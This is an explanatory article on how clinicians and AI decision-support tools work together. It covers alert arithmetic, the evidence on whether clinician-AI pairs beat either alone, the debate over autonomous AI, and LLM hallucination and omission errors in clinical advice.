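# Clinicians and AI working together: design, error and trust in clinical and health-research decisions

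## What does it mean for a clinician to work with an AI?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular patient. Some of it follows rules that people wrote by hand. A growing part is artificial intelligence (AI), which now usually means programs that learned their task from large collections of past scans, patient records or text. Their output, such as a box on an image or a paragraph of text, usually goes to a doctor or nurse, who decides what to do about it.

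Decision-support tools are harder to judge than a laboratory analyser because they supply an interpretation, whereas the analyser supplies a measurement for the clinician to interpret. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, Sánchez (2026) argues that the clinician and the system should therefore be evaluated working together. The AI alone, with no human changing its answer, may score quite differently from the clinician-AI pair, which is scored on the decision the clinician makes after seeing the AI's output. Researchers use the term complementarity when the pair does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, which is not guaranteed.

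### The main kinds of decision support

Rule-based alerts are the simplest tools. Pharmacists or physicians write a rule into the record system, such as one that shows a warning when a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, because the combination can cause bleeding. The software doesn't learn, and it shows the warning for every patient who fits the rule, even if the doctor has already lowered the warfarin dose. Clinicians who see enough unimportant warnings start to click past all of them, which is called alert fatigue.

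A risk score gives a number instead of the rule's yes or no. Software for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, estimates each patient's risk from the vital signs and laboratory results in their record. The hospital then picks the threshold above which a nurse or doctor gets an alert. A low threshold catches more sick patients but causes more false alarms. These scores can perform poorly. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already used in hospitals that reached an area under the curve of only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently. That figure is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

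Image-detection software works on scans or live video. During a colonoscopy, the software draws a box on the camera picture around anything that resembles a polyp, while the endoscopist steers the instrument and decides what to remove. In a trial of 685 patients that Repici and colleagues published in 2020, doctors using such a system found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

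Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, are the newest kind of AI that clinicians work with. OpenEvidence is the best-documented example in the United States. According to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a preprint review of early evaluations, it retrieves material from curated sources and writes an answer that cites them. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. About half (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about topics outside their own specialty, where help is most useful but a wrong answer is hardest to spot.

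Other LLM tools check the clinician's notes without being asked. AI Consult, which OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health tested in 2025 with GPT-4o, reviews the record at set points in the visit. It returns a green, yellow or red signal, and only red interrupts the clinician.

### Who acts last

The same software can do quite different jobs depending on when the clinician sees its output. If the AI gives the first opinion, the clinician sees its answer before forming a view and may stay too close to it (anchoring). If the AI is a second reader, the clinician commits to a judgement before seeing the output and may then revise it. The clinician makes the final decision in both arrangements.

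A background checker such as AI Consult alerts the clinician only when it detects a problem, and the clinician then decides what to do. Otherwise the clinician's original decision goes through, and the clinician may mistake the lack of an alert for approval.

Sorting is the role in which the AI may make the final decision. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, the Transpara software scored mammograms taken in 2021 and 2022, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read each one. Radiologists still decided every case. In a 900-person trial that Sánchez describes, an AI system that screens for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) gave its result without a specialist checking the images at the point of care. Deferral is a middle option in which the system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human.

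In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (the category that includes LLMs). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposes to weigh a device's autonomy together with the harm a wrong output could do. The scale runs from a health risk score that only informs to software that prescribes a drug by itself.

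In a survey by Sermo, a physicians' network, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage even routine decisions without oversight. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* contrasts that survey with a *JAMA* article by the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, who argue that keeping a human in the loop may make the results worse. Whether they are right depends on how well clinicians identify the AI's mistakes. A doctor who has final authority but accepts every recommendation adds nothing to accuracy, and one who overrides recommendations at random reduces it.

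### Trust and reliance

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Reducing one can increase the other. Telling staff to be sceptical of a tool, for example, may well reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a study that measures only one of them can make a bad intervention look good.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A radiologist may recall a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow, or miss a visible tumour because the software left it unmarked. Sánchez found experiments that show both kinds of mistake, with readers' accuracy dropping sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. He classes this evidence as a signal because it comes from single or design-limited studies, and he does not treat the size of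 the effect as settled.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does. A doctor may distrust a tool but follow it on a busy night shift, or think highly of it but overrule it for a particular patient. Elsevier, the scientific publisher, surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% used an AI tool for work but only 37% called AI tools trustworthy (19% in the United States). Using a tool also doesn't mean relying on it, since a physician can ask a chatbot and disregard the answer. To find out how often its staff accept bad advice, a hospital has to look at their decisions in cases where someone knows the right answer, because a questionnaire can't show this.

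Most researchers name calibrated trust as the goal, meaning trust that rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right in the case at hand. Sánchez proposes that clinicians with this kind of trust first work out their own list of possible diagnoses, then weigh the AI's answer alongside the other evidence, and re-examine the case if the two disagree. At the other extreme, clinicians anchor on the AI's output and defer to it when they disagree. He presents these as the ends of a continuum and has not shown that patients do better with the first kind of clinician.

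### What an alert is worth

How far a clinician should trust an alert depends on a calculation that many people get wrong. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the tool raises an alert. Specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it raises no alert. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are ill and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
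| Ill | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not ill | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 18 of the 20 ill patients. It also raises false alerts for 10% of the 980 others, which makes 98. Of 116 alerts, 18 are true, or about 16%. That share is the positive predictive value, and it answers the question the clinician actually has: given this alert, how likely is it that my patient is ill? In general,

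positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. If 200 of the 1,000 were ill, the identical tool would raise 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 69%. So a vendor's figures from a clinic full of sick people say little about how the alerts will hold up on a general ward.

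The example also shows why under-reliance can be understandable. A nurse who dismissed all 116 alerts unread would be right 98 times, but would leave 18 ill patients without the warning. Overall accuracy does not reflect this harm, because the tool is correct for 900 patients in 1,000, while software that never raised an alert would be correct for 980.

### How researchers test the tools

In a vignette study, clinicians answer written cases instead of treating patients. The researchers know the correct answer and can plant wrong advice, which would be unethical on a ward. But written cases leave out the conditions in which clinicians normally decide, such as interruptions and the chance to examine the patient again.

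A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets the AI, so any other differences between the groups at the start are due to luck. MASAI randomised women, and its full analysis covers 105,934 of them. Trials can also randomise clinicians, and a vignette study can be a randomised trial, so "randomised" doesn't necessarily mean that patients were involved. The one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review, which tested GPT-4, was a vignette study that randomised clinicians.

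If one doctor treats both groups in a trial that randomises single patients, what the doctor learns from the AI on one patient carries over to the next. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by randomising whole wards, clinics or hospitals. However, patients in one hospital resemble each other, so ten thousand patients in four hospitals provide much less information than ten thousand independent ones. In a stepped-wedge trial, a cluster-randomised design that researchers have used for AI in stroke care, every site eventually gets the tool, in random order.

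### Before deep learning

Computers diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors in published comparisons more than fifty years ago. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared a computer with the clinical team on 304 patients as they came in. The computer was right in 91.8% of cases and the most senior clinician to see the patient in 79.6%. The system used statistics to analyse each new patient against data from 600 earlier ones, as described in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972).

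A follow-up study, *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975), gave a simpler version of the system to staff who had never used it. Over five months, the accuracy of the clinicians' unaided diagnoses rose from 73% to 84%, but it fell again when the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback. The doctors had apparently been learning from the computer, which makes the results of a larger study harder to interpret. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered 16,737 patients in eight centres and compared a period with the computer to a baseline period before it. The types of case were well matched across the two periods, but this design cannot separate the effect of the computer's advice from the effect of its feedback to the doctors, or from anything else that changed in the meantime.

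MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules from infectious-disease specialists and the doctor's answers to questions about the patient. In a blinded evaluation in 1979, outside experts rated its choices for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford faculty. MYCIN never entered routine care. Each consultation required a long session of typing at a terminal, with no link to the patient's record.

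Hospitals adopted computer-aided detection in mammography before large studies had measured its value. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, Medicare began to pay extra for its use, and within a decade radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of US screening mammograms. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues reported from 43 facilities that it came with more false alarms and about a fifth more biopsies, without a clear gain in cancers found. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues reported on more than 600,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, in which radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Neither study was a randomised trial, but together they made a large benefit seem very unlikely.

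### Use in 2026

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them. All but 61 came through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so authorisation is weak evidence of benefit. Among the 1,357 devices the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, researchers found evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission for only three, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

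None of the 1,614 authorised devices uses an LLM, though many physicians now consult LLMs. The list omits them partly because of how US law defines a device. The definition excludes certain decision-support software whose reasoning a professional can independently review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The number of authorised devices is therefore a poor measure of how much AI clinicians use.

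The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 72% of responding physicians had at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81% because it also counts physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 figure doesn't include that group, so "doubles" slightly overstates the increase. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

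By November, more than half of US physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they used AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Much of the use involves general tools not built for medicine. Among clinicians in Elsevier's survey who use AI at work, 56% use general tools such as ChatGPT frequently or always, while 34% use tools made for clinical work that often, up from 22% a year earlier.

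## Is a clinician with AI better than either alone?

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians each spent an hour on six difficult written cases in late 2023. All of them could use their ordinary references, and half could also use GPT-4, the LLM then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Physicians earned points for the final diagnosis, other plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 working alone on the same cases scored 92%.

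Much of the later argument about whether doctors make the AI perform worse starts from that 92%, which is uncertain. It comes from three runs through six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the physicians without it is 2 to 30 percentage points. The researchers also helped GPT-4 by refining its instructions beforehand and pasting in each case with its questions, while the physicians wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM at most once. Clinicians had also already summarised the relevant facts of each case, which is a large part of the work of diagnosis.

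Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help physicians use the model better. Sánchez points out that their trial tested none of the proposed explanations, and that its interval for the effect of GPT-4 (−4 to 8 points) does not rule out a modest benefit. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration.

The same group's next trial came out better for the physicians. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases with no single right answer, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance. (*Nature Medicine* published the final version as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*.) Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%. The scores look low because the marking scheme listed every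 reasonable answer, so 40% isn't a fail. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as physicians using it, although the interval for that difference (−9.0 to 7.2 points) allows for a sizeable gap either way. The graders took no points off for wrong answers, so the GPT-4 group may have gained partly by writing more. Physicians in that group also took about two minutes longer per case.

Neither trial found that physicians using GPT-4 outperformed both unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses, and it raised their management decisions to about the level it reached alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why outperforming the unaided human is a weak test. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can pass the test by always following the AI, which makes it unclear why the person is needed.

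### Adoption and retention

Whether a pair beats the AI depends on what the clinician does when the two disagree, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the clinician is right in 75% of cases and the AI in 87%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a case that fools one of them is no more likely to fool the other. Then:

- both are right in 0.75 × 0.87 = 65.25% of cases
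- only the AI is right in 0.25 × 0.87 = 21.75%
- only the clinician is right in 0.75 × 0.13 = 9.75%
- neither is right in 0.25 × 0.13 = 3.25%

Assume that the pair gets a case right when both are right and wrong when neither is. The rest depends on two rates. The adoption rate (RAIR, for "relative AI reliance") is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right. The retention rate (RSR, for "relative self-reliance") is the share in which the clinician keeps the right answer, out of those where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. So, in percent,

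pair's accuracy = 65.25 + 21.75 × adoption rate + 9.75 × retention rate.

If adoption and retention are both 64%, the pair scores about 85.4%, which is ten points better than the clinician alone but 1.6 points worse than the AI alone. A study that compared the pair only with the clinician would report a success. In every 100 cases, the clinician corrects about 6.2 of the AI's wrong answers but replaces about 7.8 of its right answers with wrong ones. With retention still at 64%, adoption would have to exceed about 71% for the pair to outperform the AI alone.

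This clinician makes things worse because they pick the right side in 64% of disagreements, which is better than guessing, but always siding with the AI would be right in 69% (21.75 out of 31.5). A clinician who has no idea who is right, and sides with the AI in some fixed share of disagreements, always ends up with an accuracy between 75% and 87%. To beat the AI, the clinician has to pick the right side in more than 69% of disagreements.

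Outperforming the AI alone gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and the clinician's stays at 75%, the clinician is right and the AI wrong in only 3.75% of cases. A clinician who judged every disagreement correctly could therefore add 3.75 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. A clinician who kept 64% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong would have to adopt about 90% of the AI's good corrections to match the AI alone.

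### When both make the same mistakes

A blurry scan or an atypical patient can easily mislead both the clinician and the AI, so treating their errors as independent is a simplification. The table keeps the clinician at 75% and the AI at 87% but varies how often both are wrong on the same case.

| Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the clinician right | Pair's score, both rates 64% | Best possible score | Adoption needed to beat the AI, retention 64% |
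|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no shared errors) | 25% | 13% | 86.3% | 100% | 67% |
| 3.25% (independent) | 21.75% | 9.75% | 85.4% | 96.75% | 71% |
| 6.5% (twice as often) | 18.5% | 6.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% | 78% |
| 13% (all AI errors shared) | 12% | 0% | 82.7% | 87% | impossible |

In the bottom row, the clinician has no information that the AI lacks, so the pair can only match the AI or do worse. Two equally accurate AI systems can therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to a particular group of doctors.

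Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and an LLM are wrong on the same cases before adopting it. Clinicians record their diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the AI gets the same information. An evaluator then checks both against a reference answer and counts the cases in which neither, only the clinician, only the AI, or both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the AI in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so they are wrong together 2.1 times as often as expected by chance. They suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if this ratio is above 1.2.

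That threshold looks too strict. In the same example, the AI alone is right in 92.5% of cases, and the formula shows that a clinician with 64% retention needs an adoption rate of only 52% to beat it. The pair does well despite the overlap because the clinician is nearly as accurate as the AI (90.5%), and the accuracy gap matters at least as much as the overlap. A hospital would also struggle to pass the test, since Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases. They have a better case for a separate, tighter limit on shared errors that would seriously harm the patient.

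Evidence on how much human and AI errors overlap in practice is mixed. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for the AI. Results for LLMs are more hopeful. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an experiment in which people and AI made systematically different errors, and groups with several of each gave the most reliable diagnoses. The experiment used more than 2,000 written cases, 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and the answers of five LLMs. But as UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* explains, the researchers combined the answers by simulation. No physician had to decide whether to believe an AI, so the experiment shows how much accuracy could improve when errors differ, but not how much of that improvement doctors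 would achieve in practice.

### What the pooled studies found

The largest pooled analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers medicine and many other fields. It includes 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two combined. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations (about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). The combinations performed better than humans alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

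The average combines two opposite results. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They give an example from one research group that used the same set-up for different tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%.

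If the errors were independent, which is a guess, the formula gives a rough estimate that people picked the right side in about 86% of disagreements about birds and about 60% of those about hotel reviews. This difference fits the suspected explanation, which remains untested.

This result may not apply to hospitals, because the experiments' results varied widely, many used students or paid online workers, and nearly all predate the LLMs that doctors now use. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis offers little evidence about other ways to divide the work. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text, the combination came out slightly ahead (0.19), although that gain could be chance. Writing a discharge summary may be closer to this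 second kind of task than reading a scan is.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and attributes the poor average result to experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. This seems plausible, because a participant who uses an unfamiliar AI for an hour and never finds out when it was wrong has little chance of raising either rate. A radiologist who has used the same software for two years and hears about the biopsy results may do better.

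The figures for medicine alone look similar. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by the physician Rajiva Gupta in the Hindustan Times, mentions an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI pairs did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. This appears to be a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes in much the same terms. The gain over clinicians alone is good news for a hospital where a clinician has to make the decision anyway, but it doesn't help to decide whether a clinician should be required.

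Few studies of LLMs in particular have results that can be pooled. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way. Together they suggest that clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is compatible with either a large improvement or a large decline. Two studies with combined scores for diagnosis and management showed a gain of 4.88 points, but the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, runs from −32 to 41 points. The LLMs also improved the quality of clinical documents, though factual error rates in that work remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

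*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for the team. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured performance on a task over a short period, so counting the positive ones can easily give the wrong impression.

### Differences between clinicians

An average can also mislead a hospital about its own staff. Yu and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), analysed 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality in a pool of 324 patient cases. Most read 30 cases with AI predictions and another 30 without. The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality, and the researchers measured how much closer to the truth these probabilities were with AI. For example, if an abnormality is certainly present, a radiologist who moves from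 70% to 85% has improved by 15 points. The effect differed between radiologists, so the average gain is a poor guide to how much any one of them would benefit.

Suppose a hospital has one clinician with adoption and retention rates of 80% and another with rates of 48%, so that they average 64%, as in the earlier example. Working with the AI, the first clinician scores 90.5%, which beats the AI's 87% alone, while the second scores only 80.4%. The first should be checking the AI, and the second should mostly be following it on these cases.

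Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, report individual doctors' results on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Their system, PULSE, combines an LLM trained on medical reasoning with searches of the research literature. Its top diagnosis was correct in 57.3% of cases, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists and 65.9% for the one senior specialist. Five junior specialists then went through the cases again with PULSE's output and scored between 47.6% and 56.1%. All five improved, but none beat PULSE. Another six doctors, who had the output from the start, scored between 45.1% and 62.2%. The best of them got four more cases right than PULSE, which could well be luck.

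The five junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. They probably adopted PULSE's correct answers at a higher rate than this, because PULSE was also wrong in some of those cases. The rate was perhaps high enough that as many errors went uncorrected because PULSE was also wrong as because the doctors rejected its correct answers.

### Newer trials

Trials with newer tools haven't clearly shown complementarity either. ALLIANCE, a trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues published as a preprint in August 2026, gave 82 physicians at seven hospitals complex rheumatology cases. They diagnosed each case unaided, then consulted either Prof. Valmed, a certified LLM-based decision-support system, or conventional search tools. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2% to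 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional search. Physicians using the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those using search.

Yesil Science presents this result as a warning about fast, confident mistakes. It could also be good news, since a tool that gives the same accuracy in less than half the time would be worth having. But a trial of 82 doctors can't establish that the accuracy is the same, and the benefit also depends on the doctors remaining careful. The researchers flagged overconfidence and over-reliance among them.

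In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, physicians with AI did about as well as the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24, with an interval from 0.45 to 3.44, so the study could have missed a real advantage for either. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a much smaller comparison using five cases, reported average scores of 33.8 for AI alone, 33.6 for physicians with AI and 29.0 for physicians without it. As in the GPT-4 management trial, AI raised physicians' performance to about its own level, but adding physicians to the AI brought no measurable benefit.

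### The argument over AI alone

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 14 August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that autonomous AI will probably provide better care than AI-aided physicians in the cognitive parts of medicine: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they expect that having a physician check its decisions will do harm. They think autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical workflows, maybe many, by 2030.

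Two of the four have a financial interest in the answer. As Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes, Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check their evidence closely, and most of it turns out to be comparisons of AI with physicians working without it:

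- OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) adds that it spent less on tests, $2,396 per case against $2,963.
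- An AI system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, gave the best treatment recommendation in 77.1% of 461 real cases and physicians did so in 67.1%.
- In a randomised trial from 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Under standard care it took more than 56.

Other work from 2026 had similar results. According to Hindustan Times, a study in *Nature* tested an autonomous system called MIRA on 311 cases in simulated health records, and it reached 87.8% accuracy against 78.1% for physicians. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* cites, for its headline claim, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science*. Most of that study's experiments used written cases, and one used real cases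 from an emergency department.

These studies support the authors' premise better than their conclusion. MIRA's lead over physicians is close to the gap in the worked example (87% against 75%), where the physician and AI together can do better or worse than the AI alone. The result depends on adoption, retention and overlap, which a comparison of AI alone with humans alone doesn't measure. The authors base their conclusion on the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the review of 52 clinical studies. Both suggest that physicians add nothing on average to a stronger AI, but they cover only the pairs that researchers happened to test and don't show that a pair must do worse than the AI alone.

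The paper's argument gets stronger if AI keeps improving, because the clinician then has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override wrongly. The paper also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency, which means a low adoption rate in the terms used here, is strongest among highly trained experts.

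They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few studies since 2024 found physicians did as well as AI or better, for instance on cases with atypical features. A bigger problem is that accuracy counts every error the same. A doctor who changes eight correct answers on trivial matters to wrong ones but catches one fatal overdose lowers the pair's accuracy, yet leaves patients better off. The pooled figures can't show how often this happens.

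The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition, EMARKETER reports. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement clinicians' decisions and never replace them. Whyte's reply doesn't answer the narrower claim about diagnosis and prescribing, though he is surely right that written cases leave out much of what doctors do. The trials so far give little evidence that giving a doctor the final say improves the accuracy of an AI that outperforms the doctor. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a *BMJ Digital Health & AI* article from three months earlier, says that AI may now surpass humans in isolated capabilities and therefore calls for patient-centred studies in live clinical settings. It adds that many participants in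 the existing studies had never used an advanced generative AI system.

Gupta, in Hindustan Times, argues for giving AI limited autonomy within boundaries that a clinician sets. He points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The clinician chooses the target and the limits, and the software handles the doses within them. It can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. The doctor keeps control of the treatment but doesn't get a chance to overrule each correct dose.

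## How do the AI systems go wrong, and how can a hospital find out?

The calculations so far treated all AI errors alike, but clinicians catch some kinds much more easily than others. If an LLM invents a potassium result, the doctor can check it against the chart, but nothing in the answer looks wrong when the LLM leaves out a test that the patient needs.

### Invented and missing facts

An LLM writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, given all the text so far. Nothing in that process checks what it writes against the patient's record, so a false statement can read as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

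A falsehood in the prompt makes hallucination more likely, because the natural continuation of text about a disease is more text about it, even if the disease doesn't exist. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave six LLMs 300 written cases containing invented diseases, lab values or clinical signs. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the inventions in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). A cautionary prompt lowered the rate, but not to zero. Real records contain mistakes too, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* warns that a model can repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care. Its researchers found that the wording of a claim affected the models' responses more than whether the claim was correct.

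Omissions are at least as common as hallucinations. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* measured both in advice on acute stroke. When an LLM worked alone, the average hallucination rate was 33.6% and the average omission rate was 38.5%. Splitting the task between several LLM agents lowered these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%, which are still high for emergency treatment.

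Retrieval, in which the software first finds relevant passages and gives them to the model, seems to help more with invented facts. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, retrieving guidelines cut hallucinated content from 42% to 4%. But those figures came from an automated judge calibrated against human raters who could tell which answers used retrieval, so the true drop may be smaller. Retrieval also can't correct a wrong lab value in the patient's record, and a citation may be real without supporting the sentence it follows.

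### How often the advice could do serious harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents probably the most thorough recent benchmark of harmful advice, built from 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, 4,249 in all, by how much good or harm each would do. A system's response counted as a severe error if it recommended an action that all three considered severely harmful, or left out one whose omission all three considered severely harmful.

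Researchers tested 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that use retrieval, mostly in May and June 2026. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

A dangerous recommendation can look reasonable. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

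Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. So a doctor who followed the weakest system exactly would do only moderately better than one who did nothing. Following the best systems would prevent most of the harm.

The benchmark probably overstates the harm in practice. Its automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The benchmark also used puzzling outpatient cases, so its rates may not apply to simple visits or hospital wards. Wu and colleagues say the figures are not estimates of how often patients come to harm.

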